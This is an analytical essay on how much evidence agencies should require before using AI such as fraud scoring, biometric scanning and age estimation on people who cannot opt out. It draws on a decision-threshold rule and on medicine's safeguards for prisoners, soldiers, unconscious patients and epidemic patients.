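# Evidence thresholds for deploying AI where the people affected cannot opt out

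## What an evidence threshold is, and what changes when people cannot refuse

An evidence threshold is the amount and kind of evidence required before anyone may use an intervention on people. Medicine has formal thresholds for new drugs, while development economists and humanitarian agencies have looser ones for the programmes they run. The question of how much evidence to require now arises for AI in public services and aid, where agencies use or plan to use software to check identities, rank claims by suspicion and estimate ages. The question is harder there than in most other uses of AI because people who need food, an income or asylum usually have to accept whatever system the agency uses, whereas someone who dislikes a chatbot can stop using it.

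Three people will serve as examples. A refugee in a camp must have her face or iris scanned before she can collect food. Software gives a benefit claimant a fraud score based on records the benefits office already holds. A teenager without papers arrives at a border and says he is sixteen, and software estimates his age from a photograph.

The claimant is a general example and, by the government's own account, not a British one. In an answer published as UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the Department for Work and Pensions denied using AI or machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, which leaves open whether software plays a less direct part. The teenager's case is closer to a real plan. The UK Home Office, the interior ministry, intends to introduce facial age estimation at the border in 2027. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) describes what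 happens to a boy if officials take him for an adult. He goes into adult accommodation and the adult asylum procedure, and may be detained. He loses the right to have a responsible adult beside him at his interview and the more generous benefit of the doubt that child applicants get. Officials make the initial decision about his age before a social worker is involved and usually before he has consulted a lawyer.

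All three people belong to a captive population, meaning people who cannot refuse an intervention or can refuse only by giving up something they need. The claimant cannot refuse at all, because the scoring requires nothing from him and he may never learn that it happened. The refugee can refuse the scan, but then she gets no food. Whether the teenager may decline the photograph depends on the rules at that border, but he cannot leave the procedure without giving up his claim. An agency can give the refugee a real choice by having someone at the next table check a paper ration card and hand over the same food just as quickly. An alternative like this can help the claimant only if the office tells him about the score and lets him ask for a decision without it.

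Agencies usually start with a pilot, a use limited in place, time or number of people that they present as a trial. An agency might, for example, use scanners at one food distribution point for three months. The pilot is an alternative to the default, which is the way staff handle cases unless someone acts to change it. When evidence about the scanners is lacking, the default stays in place, whether that is the paper card or the scanners themselves. The default therefore affects who bears what lawyers call the burden of proof, meaning who has to supply the evidence and who loses if it is missing.

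The burden of proof goes together with a standard of proof, which is how sure a decision-maker must be that a claim is true before acting on it. Under UK asylum policy, officials must treat someone who claims to be a child as a child unless two officers independently conclude that the person's looks and demeanour "very strongly suggest" that they are "significantly over 18". The burden lies on the officers, and the standard, on paper, is high. But that standard covers only the decision about one person's age. The evidence threshold is how much the Home Office must know about age-estimation software before using it on anyone. A ministry could apply a strict standard to each case and still have no evidence threshold for the software.

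### The basic rule

Suppose an agency is deciding whether to deploy a system. If the system works, the people subject to it gain B. If it does not work, they lose H. Both quantities measure a change from the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened to the same people without the system, and both are in the same unit. Let p be the probability, on present evidence, that the system works. Then the expected result of deploying it is

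p × B − (1 − p) × H

and the expected result of leaving things alone is zero. Deployment is worthwhile only if the expression is positive, so pB has to exceed H − pH. Adding pH to both sides gives p(H + B) > H, and therefore

p > H / (H + B).

If the possible harm equals the possible benefit (H = B), the threshold is 0.5, so the agency only needs to think success is more likely than failure. If the harm is nine times the benefit (H = 9B), the threshold is 0.9. The threshold depends only on the ratio of harm to benefit, so it is the same for a system with small benefits and small harms as for one with large benefits and large harms in the same proportion.

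In medicine, Pauker and Kassirer proposed the rule as a way to decide when to treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain, though clinics have not widely adopted it. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write the same rule as 1/(1 + B/H). In their version, p is the probability of disease, B is how much better off a sick patient is with treatment than without, and H is how much worse off a healthy one is. Legal theorists independently arrived at a similar formula. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, recounts Kaplan's 1967 argument that if convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 91%. In civil cases, lawyers usually treat the two mistakes as equally bad, so the conventional threshold is 50%. However, Cheng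 (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, thinks a ratio of probabilities describes the civil standard better than any fixed cut-off.

Kaplan weighed the two errors against each other but left out the value of correct verdicts, an omission that is easy to carry over to AI. Jellema reports a correction by Lillquist, who kept the ten-to-one ratio of errors (−10 for a false conviction, −1 for a false acquittal) but gave a true conviction a value of +1 and a true acquittal a value of 0. Convicting a guilty person instead of acquitting him then gains 2, convicting an innocent person instead of acquitting him loses 10, and the threshold falls to 10/12, or 83%. Other reasonable values with the same ten-to-one ratio give thresholds from 55% to 95%. So B has to be a difference between two outcomes. If border officers would have judged the teenager correctly anyway, he gains nothing from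 software that also judges him correctly. The more often unaided officers are right, the smaller B is and the higher the threshold becomes.

Whether a system "works" depends on the staff who use it as well as the software, because the people affected never deal with the software alone. Civil Service World's *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud* (2026) is about a programme run by Britain's tax department, and its point doesn't depend on whether the department used AI. The National Audit Office approved of the search for innovative solutions but found an error that staffing problems had contributed to. To estimate p, an agency therefore needs to consider who will read the output and how rushed they will be, as well as the software's test results.

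A high threshold also does not guarantee few mistakes. Jellema points out that in courts, the balance of errors also depends on how many defendants are guilty, how good the evidence is and how well judges and juries assess it. Similarly, a ministry that sets a threshold of 0.9 can still make many mistakes if its estimates of p are poor.

### Delay, reversal and learning

Djulbegovic and colleagues apply the rule to a doctor who has no further test to order. But agencies can usually gather more evidence, though people have to wait while they do. Whether an agency should act now or gather more evidence first depends on whether it can later undo the action.

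For example, suppose a system would run for ten years, with B and H now counted per year and equal to each other, and a one-year study, harmless to everyone, would settle whether the system works. An agency that deploys at once and can never withdraw expects a net benefit of 10 × (pB − (1 − p)H). An agency that runs the study and deploys only after a good result expects 9 × pB, because it gives up one year of benefit and avoids the harm. Immediate deployment is the better choice only if p exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, compared with 0.5 under the basic rule.

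If the agency can withdraw the system at will, and a year of real use would reveal failure as surely as the study would, the most it can lose by starting now is one year of H, and the threshold drops back to 0.5. The threshold is also 0.5 if the agency cannot withdraw the system but there is no study, because it would learn nothing by waiting a year. Real studies are less conclusive than this one, but the arithmetic still explains why people who agree about B and H can disagree about whether to start: they disagree about whether the agency would notice a failure and stop.

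Delay can be harmful enough to lower the threshold considerably. Clinicians may treat for malaria even when it is not very probable, because the disease can kill and they need to act quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy to someone with a suspicious lung lesion. Both examples come from *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing*. An aid agency facing a famine is closer to the malaria case than a benefits office reviewing old claims is.

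Switching a system off also doesn't repair the harm it has done. A benefits office can pay back money it wrongly withheld, though perhaps not in time to save a tenancy, but nobody can give a sixteen-year-old back the months he spent housed among adults. Switching off may also be difficult. A UN audit raised concerns about privacy and the governance of identity data at the World Food Programme. *UN moves to renew Palantir deal despite unresolved privacy, governance risks* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the agency was preparing to renew its contract with Palantir, a data analytics company, without having settled how it would leave. An agency in that position should use a threshold closer to the 0.91 than to the 0.5.

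### Why the cost of error decides how much evidence is enough

The rule has a counterpart in the philosophy of science. Evidence comes in degrees, but a decision to act is yes or no, so somebody has to decide how much evidence is enough to act. *Rational decision making in medicine* describes the threshold as the link between the evidence and the decision. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that setting this threshold involves ethics. *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi, 1982) lays out his argument. To accept or reject a hypothesis, scientists must decide whether the evidence is strong enough, and that decision depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake", so scientists, as scientists, make value judgments. Rudner's example was the hypothesis that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of some toxic ingredient, which anyone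 would want to confirm very thoroughly before accepting.

Isaac Levi objected that accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it, and Audi largely agrees. A scientist may accept on purely scientific grounds that the drug is harmless and still refuse to support its general use until there have been more tests. This is a good objection to Rudner's claim about science, but it doesn't allow a ministry to ignore the consequences of mistakes. Deploying a system is acting on a hypothesis, and on both Levi's view and Rudner's, whoever acts has to ask what happens if the hypothesis is false.

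The philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists cannot, in practice, just report probabilities and leave officials to weigh the consequences. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, she finds inductive risk, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis, at every stage of research. Her main case is a study of whether dioxins, a group of industrial pollutants, cause cancer in rats. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver on three occasions and counted different numbers of tumours each time. On the last occasion, seven experts could not readily agree and took majority votes. Pathologists may understate the danger of dioxins by calling every borderline growth benign, or overstate it by calling them all malignant. Regulators who see only the final count cannot tell how the pathologists classified those growths.

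Douglas adds that with any single test, one can only trade false positives against false negatives. Reducing both takes a better test, and better tests cost money. At the prices she quotes, one two-year study of 200 rats costs about $3 million. The people who evaluate AI systems make similar choices when they pick the photographs for an age-estimation test or decide how wide a margin around eighteen to allow. If they choose wrongly, the teenager bears the consequences. So the p that reaches the official already reflects some weighing of errors, before the official considers B and H. An evidence threshold that requires only a figure, and not an account of how the testers handled doubtful cases, leaves that weighing unexamined.

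### Exit and voice

So far the reasoning would apply equally to people who are free to say no. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people can respond to a failing organisation by leaving, which he called exit, or by staying and complaining, which he called voice. A captive population lacks the first option.

People who can refuse can set their own thresholds. The medical model of Djulbegovic and colleagues allows for this by letting the patient decide how heavily harm counts. If the benefit and harm are equal, a patient who weighs the harm three times as heavily as the benefit has a threshold of 0.75, while another with the same prognosis may accept 0.4. If both are free to refuse, a doctor can offer them a risky treatment without settling whose weights are right. Their consent justifies the risk, subject to medicine's other rules. For the refugee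 at the food scanner, the agency has chosen the weights, and her consent does much less to justify the risk. She will agree as long as the scan seems better than going hungry, so her agreement shows only that she expects the harm to be smaller than the loss of a ration.

When people can leave, their departures also alert the operator to problems. A shop that mistreats its customers loses sales and can look into the cause, but if refugees are mistreated through the use of a scanner, the queue is just as long the next morning. With a fraud system, failure can even look like success, because when the office wrongly stops payments and the claimants give up, spending falls and the accounts may show a saving. In the ten-year example, the threshold fell back to 0.5 only because failure became apparent within a year of use. If nobody can leave and nobody is measuring, a failing system can run for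 the full ten years.

A shop that harms its customers also bears some of the harm itself when they leave. A benefits office doesn't lose its claimants, so most of H falls on them. Suppose the full harm is nine times the benefit, which calls for p above 0.9. If the office counts all of the benefit but only a ninth of the harm, it will calculate a threshold of 0.5. This can happen without any callousness if staff count only the costs that show up in their budget.

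Voice might make up for some of this, and Hirschman did not think more exit was always better. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that he got the idea from the Nigerian railways, which performed poorly despite competition from trucks. He explained that the most vocal customers had switched to trucks, so nobody was left to complain forcefully to the railway. By that logic, people who cannot leave should complain the loudest, and sometimes they do. A steep rise in the price of water or petrol, for example, can bring crowds into the streets. Game theorists who later formalised Hirschman's scheme concluded instead that a government can ignore complaints from people who cannot leave.

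Which of them is right depends a good deal on whether the people affected can organise and whether the institution needs their support. A newly arrived teenager has no vote and no organisation. He cannot appeal against the first decision on his age, and according to Jha, his only recourse is judicial review. When the UK Supreme Court upheld the policy in 2021, it held that mistaken decisions should be challenged one at a time, so children who are wrongly assessed have to find the errors themselves.

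Aid recipients have more ways to give feedback but not obviously more influence. Drawing on Somalia, Tindall (2024) finds in *Beyond accountability as feedback* that what agencies call accountability to affected people consists mostly of ways to give feedback, with far less attention to how anyone could hold a powerful agency to account. ALNAP, a network that studies the performance of humanitarian aid, reports that agencies set up more feedback and consultation mechanisms over a decade, but recipients saw little improvement in either. A complaint line provides useful evidence about a system only if someone who can stop the system has to read the complaints.

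### The case against waiting

The best argument against a high evidence threshold is that people who cannot refuse a new system cannot refuse the old one either, so every year spent studying the new one is another year of the old one's errors. The British record on age decisions shows how serious those errors can be. Jha cites a count by the Refugee Council and two other organisations of more than 1,300 children whom officials wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. A consortium of children's charities recorded at least 326 more in the second half of 2025. When the Independent Chief Inspector sampled 100 initial decisions, the sample included 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults and whose cases local authorities later decided. Of those 29, 22 turned out to be children. These cases were probably reviewed because there was some reason for doubt, so 76%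 is not the error rate for everyone the Home Office treated as an adult.

The rule accounts for this argument, because the worse the present system is, the larger B can be. If the benefit of a working tool is three times what the agency first assumed, a harm of 9B becomes a harm of 3B, and the threshold falls from 0.9 to 0.75. Going without AI also carries risk, as it does for a boy whom two tired officers are about to misjudge, but critics of AI in aid and welfare sometimes write as though only the machine were risky.

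But a bad record doesn't change p, and it makes B large only if the software corrects the mistakes that officers actually make. If the software misjudges the same faces, the boy is still misjudged, and now a number counts against him as well. During the delay, the ministry could also improve its current procedure, for example by sending more of the doubtful cases to social workers or applying the "very strongly suggest" standard more strictly than its officers seem to. The software would then have to improve on that procedure instead of the present one, which makes B smaller and raises the threshold again.

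## How medicine sets the bar, and its extra rules for people who cannot refuse

In medicine, the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to sell the treatment. Since 1962, companies have had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new drug is effective as well as safe before they can sell it in the United States.

The company, or sponsor, usually tests a drug in three phases. In phase 1, a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, take the drug so that researchers can see how the body handles it and what doses people tolerate. In phase 2, researchers look for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. In phase 3, they compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in hundreds or thousands of patients. Approval rests mainly on what are called pivotal trials.

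By law, the sponsor must supply "substantial evidence" of effectiveness from "adequate and well-controlled investigations". The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for sponsors, explains that the investigations have to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous recovery, the placebo effect and biased observation. This means establishing the counterfactual, usually by randomly assigning who gets the drug. The FDA must also find that the benefits outweigh the risks, and it may expect a larger and more certain benefit from a riskier drug. This follows the basic rule that the threshold rises with H.

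### One trial or two

A useless drug can do well in a trial by luck. By convention, a trial succeeds only if chance alone would produce a result that good at most 2.5% of the time, which statisticians call a one-sided significance level of 0.025. A useless drug passes one such trial 1 time in 40. If it has to pass two independent trials, it passes both 1 time in 1,600 (1/40 × 1/40).

The share of approved drugs that are useless also depends on how many of the candidates work. Suppose sponsors bring 1,000 drugs to pivotal trials, 100 of them work, and a trial detects a working drug 80% of the time. One trial passes 80 working drugs and about 22 useless ones, so more than a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. Two trials pass 64 working drugs and, on average, about half a useless one. The second trial removes nearly all the useless drugs but also rejects 16 that work. If 500 of the 1,000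 candidates had worked, a single trial would have passed 400 working drugs and 12 or 13 useless ones, and the case for a second trial would be much weaker.

For decades the FDA generally read the law as calling for two trials, although since 1997 Congress has also allowed one trial plus confirmatory evidence, such as trials of the same drug in a related disease. In February 2026, two of the agency's leaders announced in *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026) that one trial plus confirmatory evidence was now the default. They accept the arithmetic but argue that it describes companies testing inert substances. More of the 1,000 candidates in the example would work, they argue, because companies now know much more about how a drug acts before testing it. They add that two trials with poor control groups can mislead as easily as one, and that a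 pivotal trial costs $30 million to $150 million. The FDA may still ask for a second trial if, for example, a drug's mechanism is vague or the first trial used a surrogate measure.

The revised draft guidance, released in June, partly addresses the statistical objection. The FDA now warns that 0.025 may be too lax for a single trial when there was little reason to expect the drug to work. For deadly diseases without good treatments, it may accept a looser level. The FDA also dropped language from its 2019 draft that treated one trial as equivalent to two, because sponsors who run one trial must always add confirmatory evidence.

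In practice, approval on one trial was already common. BioSpace's *FDA's One Trial Policy Not a Revolution but a Potentially Risky Evolution* reports that 66% of new drugs approved in 2024 were approved on one trial, and Robert Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that from 2017 approvals most often rested on one study. The one-trial policy changes who has to make the argument. Steven Grossman, a regulatory consultant, told BioSpace that sponsors used to have to persuade the FDA that one study was enough, whereas now one is enough unless the FDA tells them otherwise. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) likewise suggests that the burden of justifying a second trial may shift to the FDA.

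Critics have objected to how the FDA made the change at least as much as to the change itself. In Al-Faruque (2026), *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, the former FDA official Peter Pitts asks what data drove the decision and whether anyone was consulted. Robert Califf, a former commissioner, found the reasoning sensible but thought a short journal article left too much unexplained. In *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from its newsletter Worst Pills, Best Pills, the consumer group Public Citizen complains that the FDA was inconsistent in approving a new use of the drug leucovorin in March on case reports and a literature review while turning away drugs for other rare diseases. European regulators have accepted single trials since 2001 if the results are exceptionally compelling, but their leaders argued in September against making one trial a rigid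 default, according to Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply*. In early December the guidance was still a draft, both people who wrote the February article had left, and, as Bascom and Cooper (2026) report in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner*, the agency was getting its third head of the year.

### Should the error rate depend on the disease?

The 2.5% limit is the same for a fatal cancer as for hay fever. *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) calculated what the limit would be if regulators weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a useful one. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and had no effective treatment, the best limit was between 23.9% and 27.8%, about ten times the conventional one. For prostate cancer it was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so by this calculation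 the conventional limit is too lax for that disease. An earlier version with the same title (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) put the best limit at 16.6% for cirrhosis of the liver and 8.1% for heart disease caused by high blood pressure.

The method is closely related to the basic rule. Let π be the probability, before the trial, that the drug works. Let α be the chance that the trial passes a useless drug and β the chance that it fails a useful one. If approving a useless drug costs H and rejecting a useful one costs B, the expected cost of a wrong decision is

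(1 − π) × α × H + π × β × B.

For a trial of a given size, raising α lowers β, and the best α minimizes the total. Using this α is equivalent to approving the drug whenever the probability that it works, given the trial's result, is above H/(H + B). Montazerhodjat and Lo also count the harm to people who get an ineffective treatment during the trial, and they choose the trial's size together with α. A drug meant for 100,000 patients therefore gets a bigger trial than one meant for 10,000.

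They estimate the harm from each kind of error using statistics on how much death and disability each disease causes, but acknowledge that a dying patient and a drug company's shareholders would weigh the errors differently. The calculation doesn't consider whether patients can refuse, so it would produce the same lax limit for a cancer drug that patients may decline as for one that a government forced on them.

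### Surrogate measures and late trials

The best-known gap in medicine's rules involves surrogate measures, which are easy to measure and stand in for the outcome that matters. After a heart attack, people with frequent extra heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, so doctors prescribed them expecting to save lives. In the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), investigators first confirmed that a drug suppressed a patient's extra beats, then randomly assigned the patient to keep taking it or to take a placebo. Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that the drugs more than doubled the death rate, despite suppressing the extra beats. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo.

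Other surrogates have turned out well. The FDA approved the leukaemia drug imatinib in 2001 based on patients' blood counts, and Prasad and Makary point out that deaths from the disease then fell sharply enough to show up in national statistics. But nobody can tell a good surrogate from a bad one without measuring the real outcome at some point.

Since 1992, the FDA has been able to grant accelerated approval to a drug for a serious disease if it improves a surrogate measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit. The sponsor must then confirm the benefit in a further trial. In 2022 the inspector general of the US health department counted 278 accelerated approvals, of which 104 had incomplete confirmatory trials, and 35 of those were past their planned completion date. Makena, a drug for preventing premature birth, won accelerated approval in 2011. In 2019 its confirmatory trial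 found no benefit, but the FDA did not get it off the market until 2023. The sponsor of a drug already on sale has little reason to hurry, much like an agency whose pilot is already running. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has been able to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before it grants approval.

### Prisoners

A patient who distrusts an approved drug can choose not to take it. Medicine has separate rules for people who are less free to refuse, and it developed those for prisoners in response to a long record of abuse.

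In 1972, FDA officials estimated that more than 90% of experimental drugs in the United States were first tested on prisoners. At Holmesburg Prison in Philadelphia, the dermatologist Albert Kligman ran experiments for companies and the army from the early 1950s until 1974. In one, funded by Dow Chemical, he applied dioxin to the skin of about 70 inmates. The men had signed forms and were paid, but they had few other ways to earn as much, so they consented in the same sense as the refugee who agrees to an iris scan because she needs to eat.

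The US health department responded in 1978 with Subpart C of its rules on human research (45 CFR 46), which covers research that it conducts or funds. Subpart C allows research on prisoners for only a few purposes, so researchers can no longer test a new skin cream on inmates just because they are easy to find. Researchers may study imprisonment, criminal behaviour or prisons as institutions if the risk is minimal, meaning no greater than healthy people meet in daily life or at a routine check-up. They may study problems that particularly affect prisoners, such as hepatitis or addiction, after the department has consulted experts and published a notice. They may also study treatments that have a "reasonable probability" of improving the participant's own health or well-being.

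Prisoners still have to consent, and the rules are meant to make their consent more meaningful. The food, pay or medical care on offer must not be so much better than ordinary prison conditions that an inmate can no longer weigh the risks properly. Parole boards may not take participation into account, and researchers must tell prisoners this. The study's ethics board must include a prisoner or someone who can represent prisoners, and most of its other members must have no connection with the prison.

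Another of these conditions would be easy to apply to AI. It requires that the risks be ones that volunteers outside prison would accept, so the choices of people who can refuse limit the risks imposed on people who can't. An aid agency could do something similar by first offering its scanners at a site where a paper card works just as well, and counting how many people choose the card.

Such protections can also exclude people from trials they want to join. When the FDA tried in 1980 to apply similar restrictions to drug trials in general, inmates in Michigan sued for the right to take part, and the agency suspended its rule the following year. During the AIDS epidemic, promising drugs were often available only in trials that prisoners could not easily join. In 2006, an Institute of Medicine panel proposed replacing the list of permitted purposes with a weighing of risks and benefits in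 each study, but the list is still in place.

### Soldiers

Soldiers' right to refuse a drug depends on whether it has met the evidence threshold for approval. A commander can order troops to take a drug that the FDA has approved for the intended purpose. Otherwise, the military must get their consent, unless someone with the authority waives that requirement.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the US Defense Department feared that Iraq would use the nerve agent soman. It wanted troops to take pyridostigmine bromide before any exposure, because in animals the drug made the standard antidotes work better. Doctors had prescribed pyridostigmine for myasthenia gravis, a muscle disease, since the 1950s, so they knew a good deal about its safety, at least in those patients. But nobody could ethically expose volunteers to soman to test whether the drug worked in humans. In December 1990 the FDA issued a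 rule that let it waive consent when combat made consent "not feasible", then granted a waiver for pyridostigmine. A soldier challenged the rule in *Doe v. Sullivan* and lost.

About 250,000 American troops took the pills. Iraq is not known to have used soman, so the war produced no evidence on whether they worked. It produced little good evidence on their safety either, because the military kept poor records of who had taken them and failed to give many soldiers the information it had promised. When veterans later fell ill with fatigue, pain and memory problems, researchers had to rely largely on what the veterans remembered taking. In 2000 the Institute of Medicine found the evidence inadequate to determine whether the pills had lasting effects. In 2008 a committee that Congress had set up concluded that the pills were one of the causes of the veterans' illness.

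In 1998, Congress made the president the only person who can waive soldiers' consent to an unapproved drug, and required the waiver to be in writing. The FDA approved pyridostigmine for use against soman in 2003 under its Animal Rule. The FDA says this rule allows animal studies to establish effectiveness against toxic agents when human trials would be unethical or infeasible. The military can now order troops to take the pills, though no human trial has tested them against soman.

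The Defense Department made the anthrax vaccine compulsory in 1998, which led to a longer fight. The main trial supporting the vaccine took place in the 1950s among workers in goat-hair mills, where most infections were of the skin. The military was worried about inhaled anthrax, but the trial recorded only five cases of it, none in fully vaccinated workers. Six unnamed plaintiffs sued, and in December 2003 a federal judge, Emmet Sullivan, halted the programme because the FDA had never issued a final ruling that the vaccine's licence covered inhaled anthrax. The FDA issued one eight days later. In October 2004 Sullivan struck down that ruling because the FDA had not given the public a proper chance to comment, and he halted compulsory vaccination again.

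The vaccine was voluntary for a while, and about half of the troops offered it refused. The FDA issued a new ruling in 2005 after public comment, and the next year the department announced that vaccination would again be compulsory for troops at higher risk. Later reviews supported the vaccine's safety, so the refusals don't show that it was a bad one, but they do show how much doubt the orders had concealed. The central question in the case was whether evidence for one use covered another. The same question arises for software when an agency has tested a face-matching system for unlocking staff phones and wants to use it on refugees.

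### Unconscious patients

A patient in cardiac arrest cannot consent, and his family may be an hour away. Doctors still have to treat him, and the treatments they use may never have been properly tested. To find out what works, they have to assign such patients to different treatments at random.

The usual justification for random assignment is clinical equipoise, which the philosopher Benjamin Freedman described in 1987 as honest disagreement among expert clinicians about which treatment is better. Individual doctors may prefer one treatment, but as long as the profession is divided, no patient in the trial gets care that experts agree is inferior. Franklin Miller and Howard Brody object that this confuses research with treatment. They argue that researchers owe participants protection from exploitation and excessive risk, but not the best available care. Their objection carries less weight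 for unconscious patients, who are there for treatment and never agreed to take part in research.

Since 1996 the FDA has allowed emergency trials without consent under strict conditions (21 CFR 50.24). Patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. Researchers must have no way to get consent in time or to identify likely patients in advance, and the trial must be impracticable without the exception. Animal and other preclinical studies must support the prospect of direct benefit to each patient. The rule requires much less evidence than approval does, but it allows treatment without consent only in a study that can show whether the treatment works.

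Several safeguards take the place of consent. Before the trial starts, the researchers must consult the communities patients will come from and publish the plans and risks. They must try to reach a relative in time for the relative to object. An independent committee monitors the results as they come in. Afterwards, the researchers must tell the patient or family what happened, let them withdraw, and publish the findings.

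These safeguards can be weak in practice. From 2003 to 2006, researchers tested PolyHeme, a blood substitute, on badly injured patients in the United States. Residents could opt out in advance by wearing a special bracelet, but only if they had heard of the trial and planned for the possibility of an accident. Critics accepted the use of PolyHeme in ambulances, which rarely carry blood, but objected that some patients kept receiving it in hospitals where real blood was available. Of the 714 patients, 13.4% of those assigned to PolyHeme died within 30 days, compared with 9.6% of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, but the FDA did not approve the product.

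The CRASH trial shows why research on people who cannot consent can be worth doing. For about thirty years, many doctors had given steroids to people with serious head injuries to reduce swelling in the brain. Researchers randomly assigned 10,008 patients, most of them unable to consent, to steroids or placebo. The investigators reported in 2004 that 21.1% of the patients on steroids died within two weeks, compared with 17.9% on placebo, or about one extra death for every 31 patients treated. Nobody had asked earlier patients to consent to the untested treatment either, because it was the default.

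### Patients in epidemics

Ebola patients are often conscious, but they are unlikely to refuse the only drug available when they are in an isolation ward with a disease that kills about half of those who catch it. During the West African epidemic of 2014, the World Health Organization (WHO) convened a panel that found it ethical to offer treatments tested only in laboratories and animals. WHO later set out the conditions for this in a framework called monitored emergency use of unregistered and experimental interventions (MEURI).

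WHO's MEURI framework allows doctors to use an unproven treatment when no proven one exists and a trial cannot start immediately. At least laboratory or animal data must support the treatment, and a scientific committee must judge that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The country's authorities and an ethics committee must approve its use, and the patient must consent. Doctors must record the results and share them promptly. WHO meant the framework as a bridge to a trial, so emergency use should not delay one.

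The Democratic Republic of the Congo followed this sequence. When Ebola broke out in the east of the country in August 2018, doctors gave patients experimental drugs under MEURI. In November, Congolese and American researchers started the PALM trial, which randomly assigned each patient to one of several experimental drugs. ZMapp, which had looked promising in an earlier, smaller trial, served as the comparison instead of a placebo. Patients or their guardians gave consent. Attackers set fire to two of the treatment centres during the trial, but the researchers continued. Mulangu and colleagues published the results in 2019.

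| Treatment | Patients | Deaths within 28 days | Death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZMapp | 169 | 84 | 49.7% |
| Remdesivir | 175 | 93 | 53.1% |
| MAb114 | 174 | 61 | 35.1% |
| REGN-EB3 | 155 | 52 | 33.5% |

REGN-EB3 was added to the trial late. Among patients who enrolled after that, 51.3% of those given ZMapp died, so REGN-EB3 saved about one more life than ZMapp for every six patients treated. In August 2019 an independent board reviewed the interim results, found that REGN-EB3 had met a stopping rule for success, and recommended ending the comparison. From then on, patients received one of the two better drugs.

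Careful record-keeping under MEURI would probably not have shown which drug worked best. Patients who arrived with little virus in their blood were far more likely to survive on any of the drugs, so a centre that saw patients early would have had good results with whichever drug it favoured. Doctors who chose ZMapp or remdesivir before the trial were making a reasonable guess, and it took random assignment to show that this choice led to more deaths.

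### What medicine requires in place of consent

| Group | Who may be included | Evidence needed first | What replaces or protects consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoners | People in studies of prison, of problems common among prisoners, or of treatments for their own benefit | For treatments, a reasonable probability of benefit | Consent remains, with limits on inducements, no effect on parole, and a prisoner or representative on the board |
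| Soldiers | Troops facing a military threat | Approval for the intended use, sometimes on animal data | An order if the drug is approved; otherwise consent or a presidential waiver |
| Unconscious patients | People in mortal danger whose treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory | Animal and other preclinical support for a direct benefit | Community consultation, publication, independent monitoring, a relative's chance to object |
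| Epidemic patients | People with no proven treatment, when a trial cannot start at once | Laboratory or animal data and a favourable expert judgment | Consent remains, with official and ethical approval and shared results |

None of these rules demands stronger proof of benefit when people cannot refuse. For the emergency patients, the Ebola patients and the soldiers, the law accepts weaker evidence than it normally requires for approval, because the danger is urgent or better evidence cannot be obtained.

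The extra protection takes other forms. Outside the military, an experimental treatment generally has to offer some benefit to the person who bears the risk. Where research offers no such benefit, as in studies of prison life, the risk must be small. Someone other than the person running the study has to approve it. In emergency trials and epidemics, using the treatment must also produce evidence about whether it works. An independent committee with a stopping rule makes it more likely that a failure will be found early and the harm will end, which helps justify the lower threshold. The Gulf War pills were an exception, because the military got its waiver and then failed to collect the information that might have shown whether the waiver was a mistake.

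### How far the comparison with AI holds

Some of this applies fairly directly to public agencies. Minutes saved per case are a surrogate measure, like extra heartbeats, and a benefits office can save time while wrongly refusing more people. Like a drug company, an agency that has paid for a system has an interest in its success. A harmful default can also go unexamined for decades, as the steroids tested in the CRASH trial did.

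The comparison is weaker on who benefits. Doctors give Ebola patients a drug to help those patients, while a benefits office scores claimants for fraud to save public money, and at best nothing changes for an honest claimant. A fraud score would therefore fail the emergency rule's test of direct benefit. Age estimation might pass, but only for teenagers whom officers would otherwise take for adults. Public health also restricts some people for the sake of others, as in quarantine, and defenders of fraud scoring could cite this. But quarantine needs its own justification, and an agency that relies on the parallel can no longer present the system as a service to the people it scores.

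A drug company must persuade the FDA, which doesn't profit from the drug, but a ministry that buys software is often sponsor, regulator and prescriber at once. When an American agency studies its own programme, the federal rules on human research may not apply, because they exempt many studies of public benefit programmes (45 CFR 46.104(d)(5)). Unlike a drug, which has the same chemical composition in every hospital, software changes with each update, so evidence for one version may not hold for the next.

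Other differences make it harder for agencies to excuse a lack of evidence. Nobody can test a drug's effects on a patient without giving it to her, but an agency can run software in shadow mode, meaning on real cases without letting the output influence any decision. This will reveal many of the software's own errors before they hurt anyone, and it costs far less than a pivotal trial, but it won't show how staff would respond to the output. Agencies can use randomised trials to measure the effects on people, as researchers already do for medical AI.

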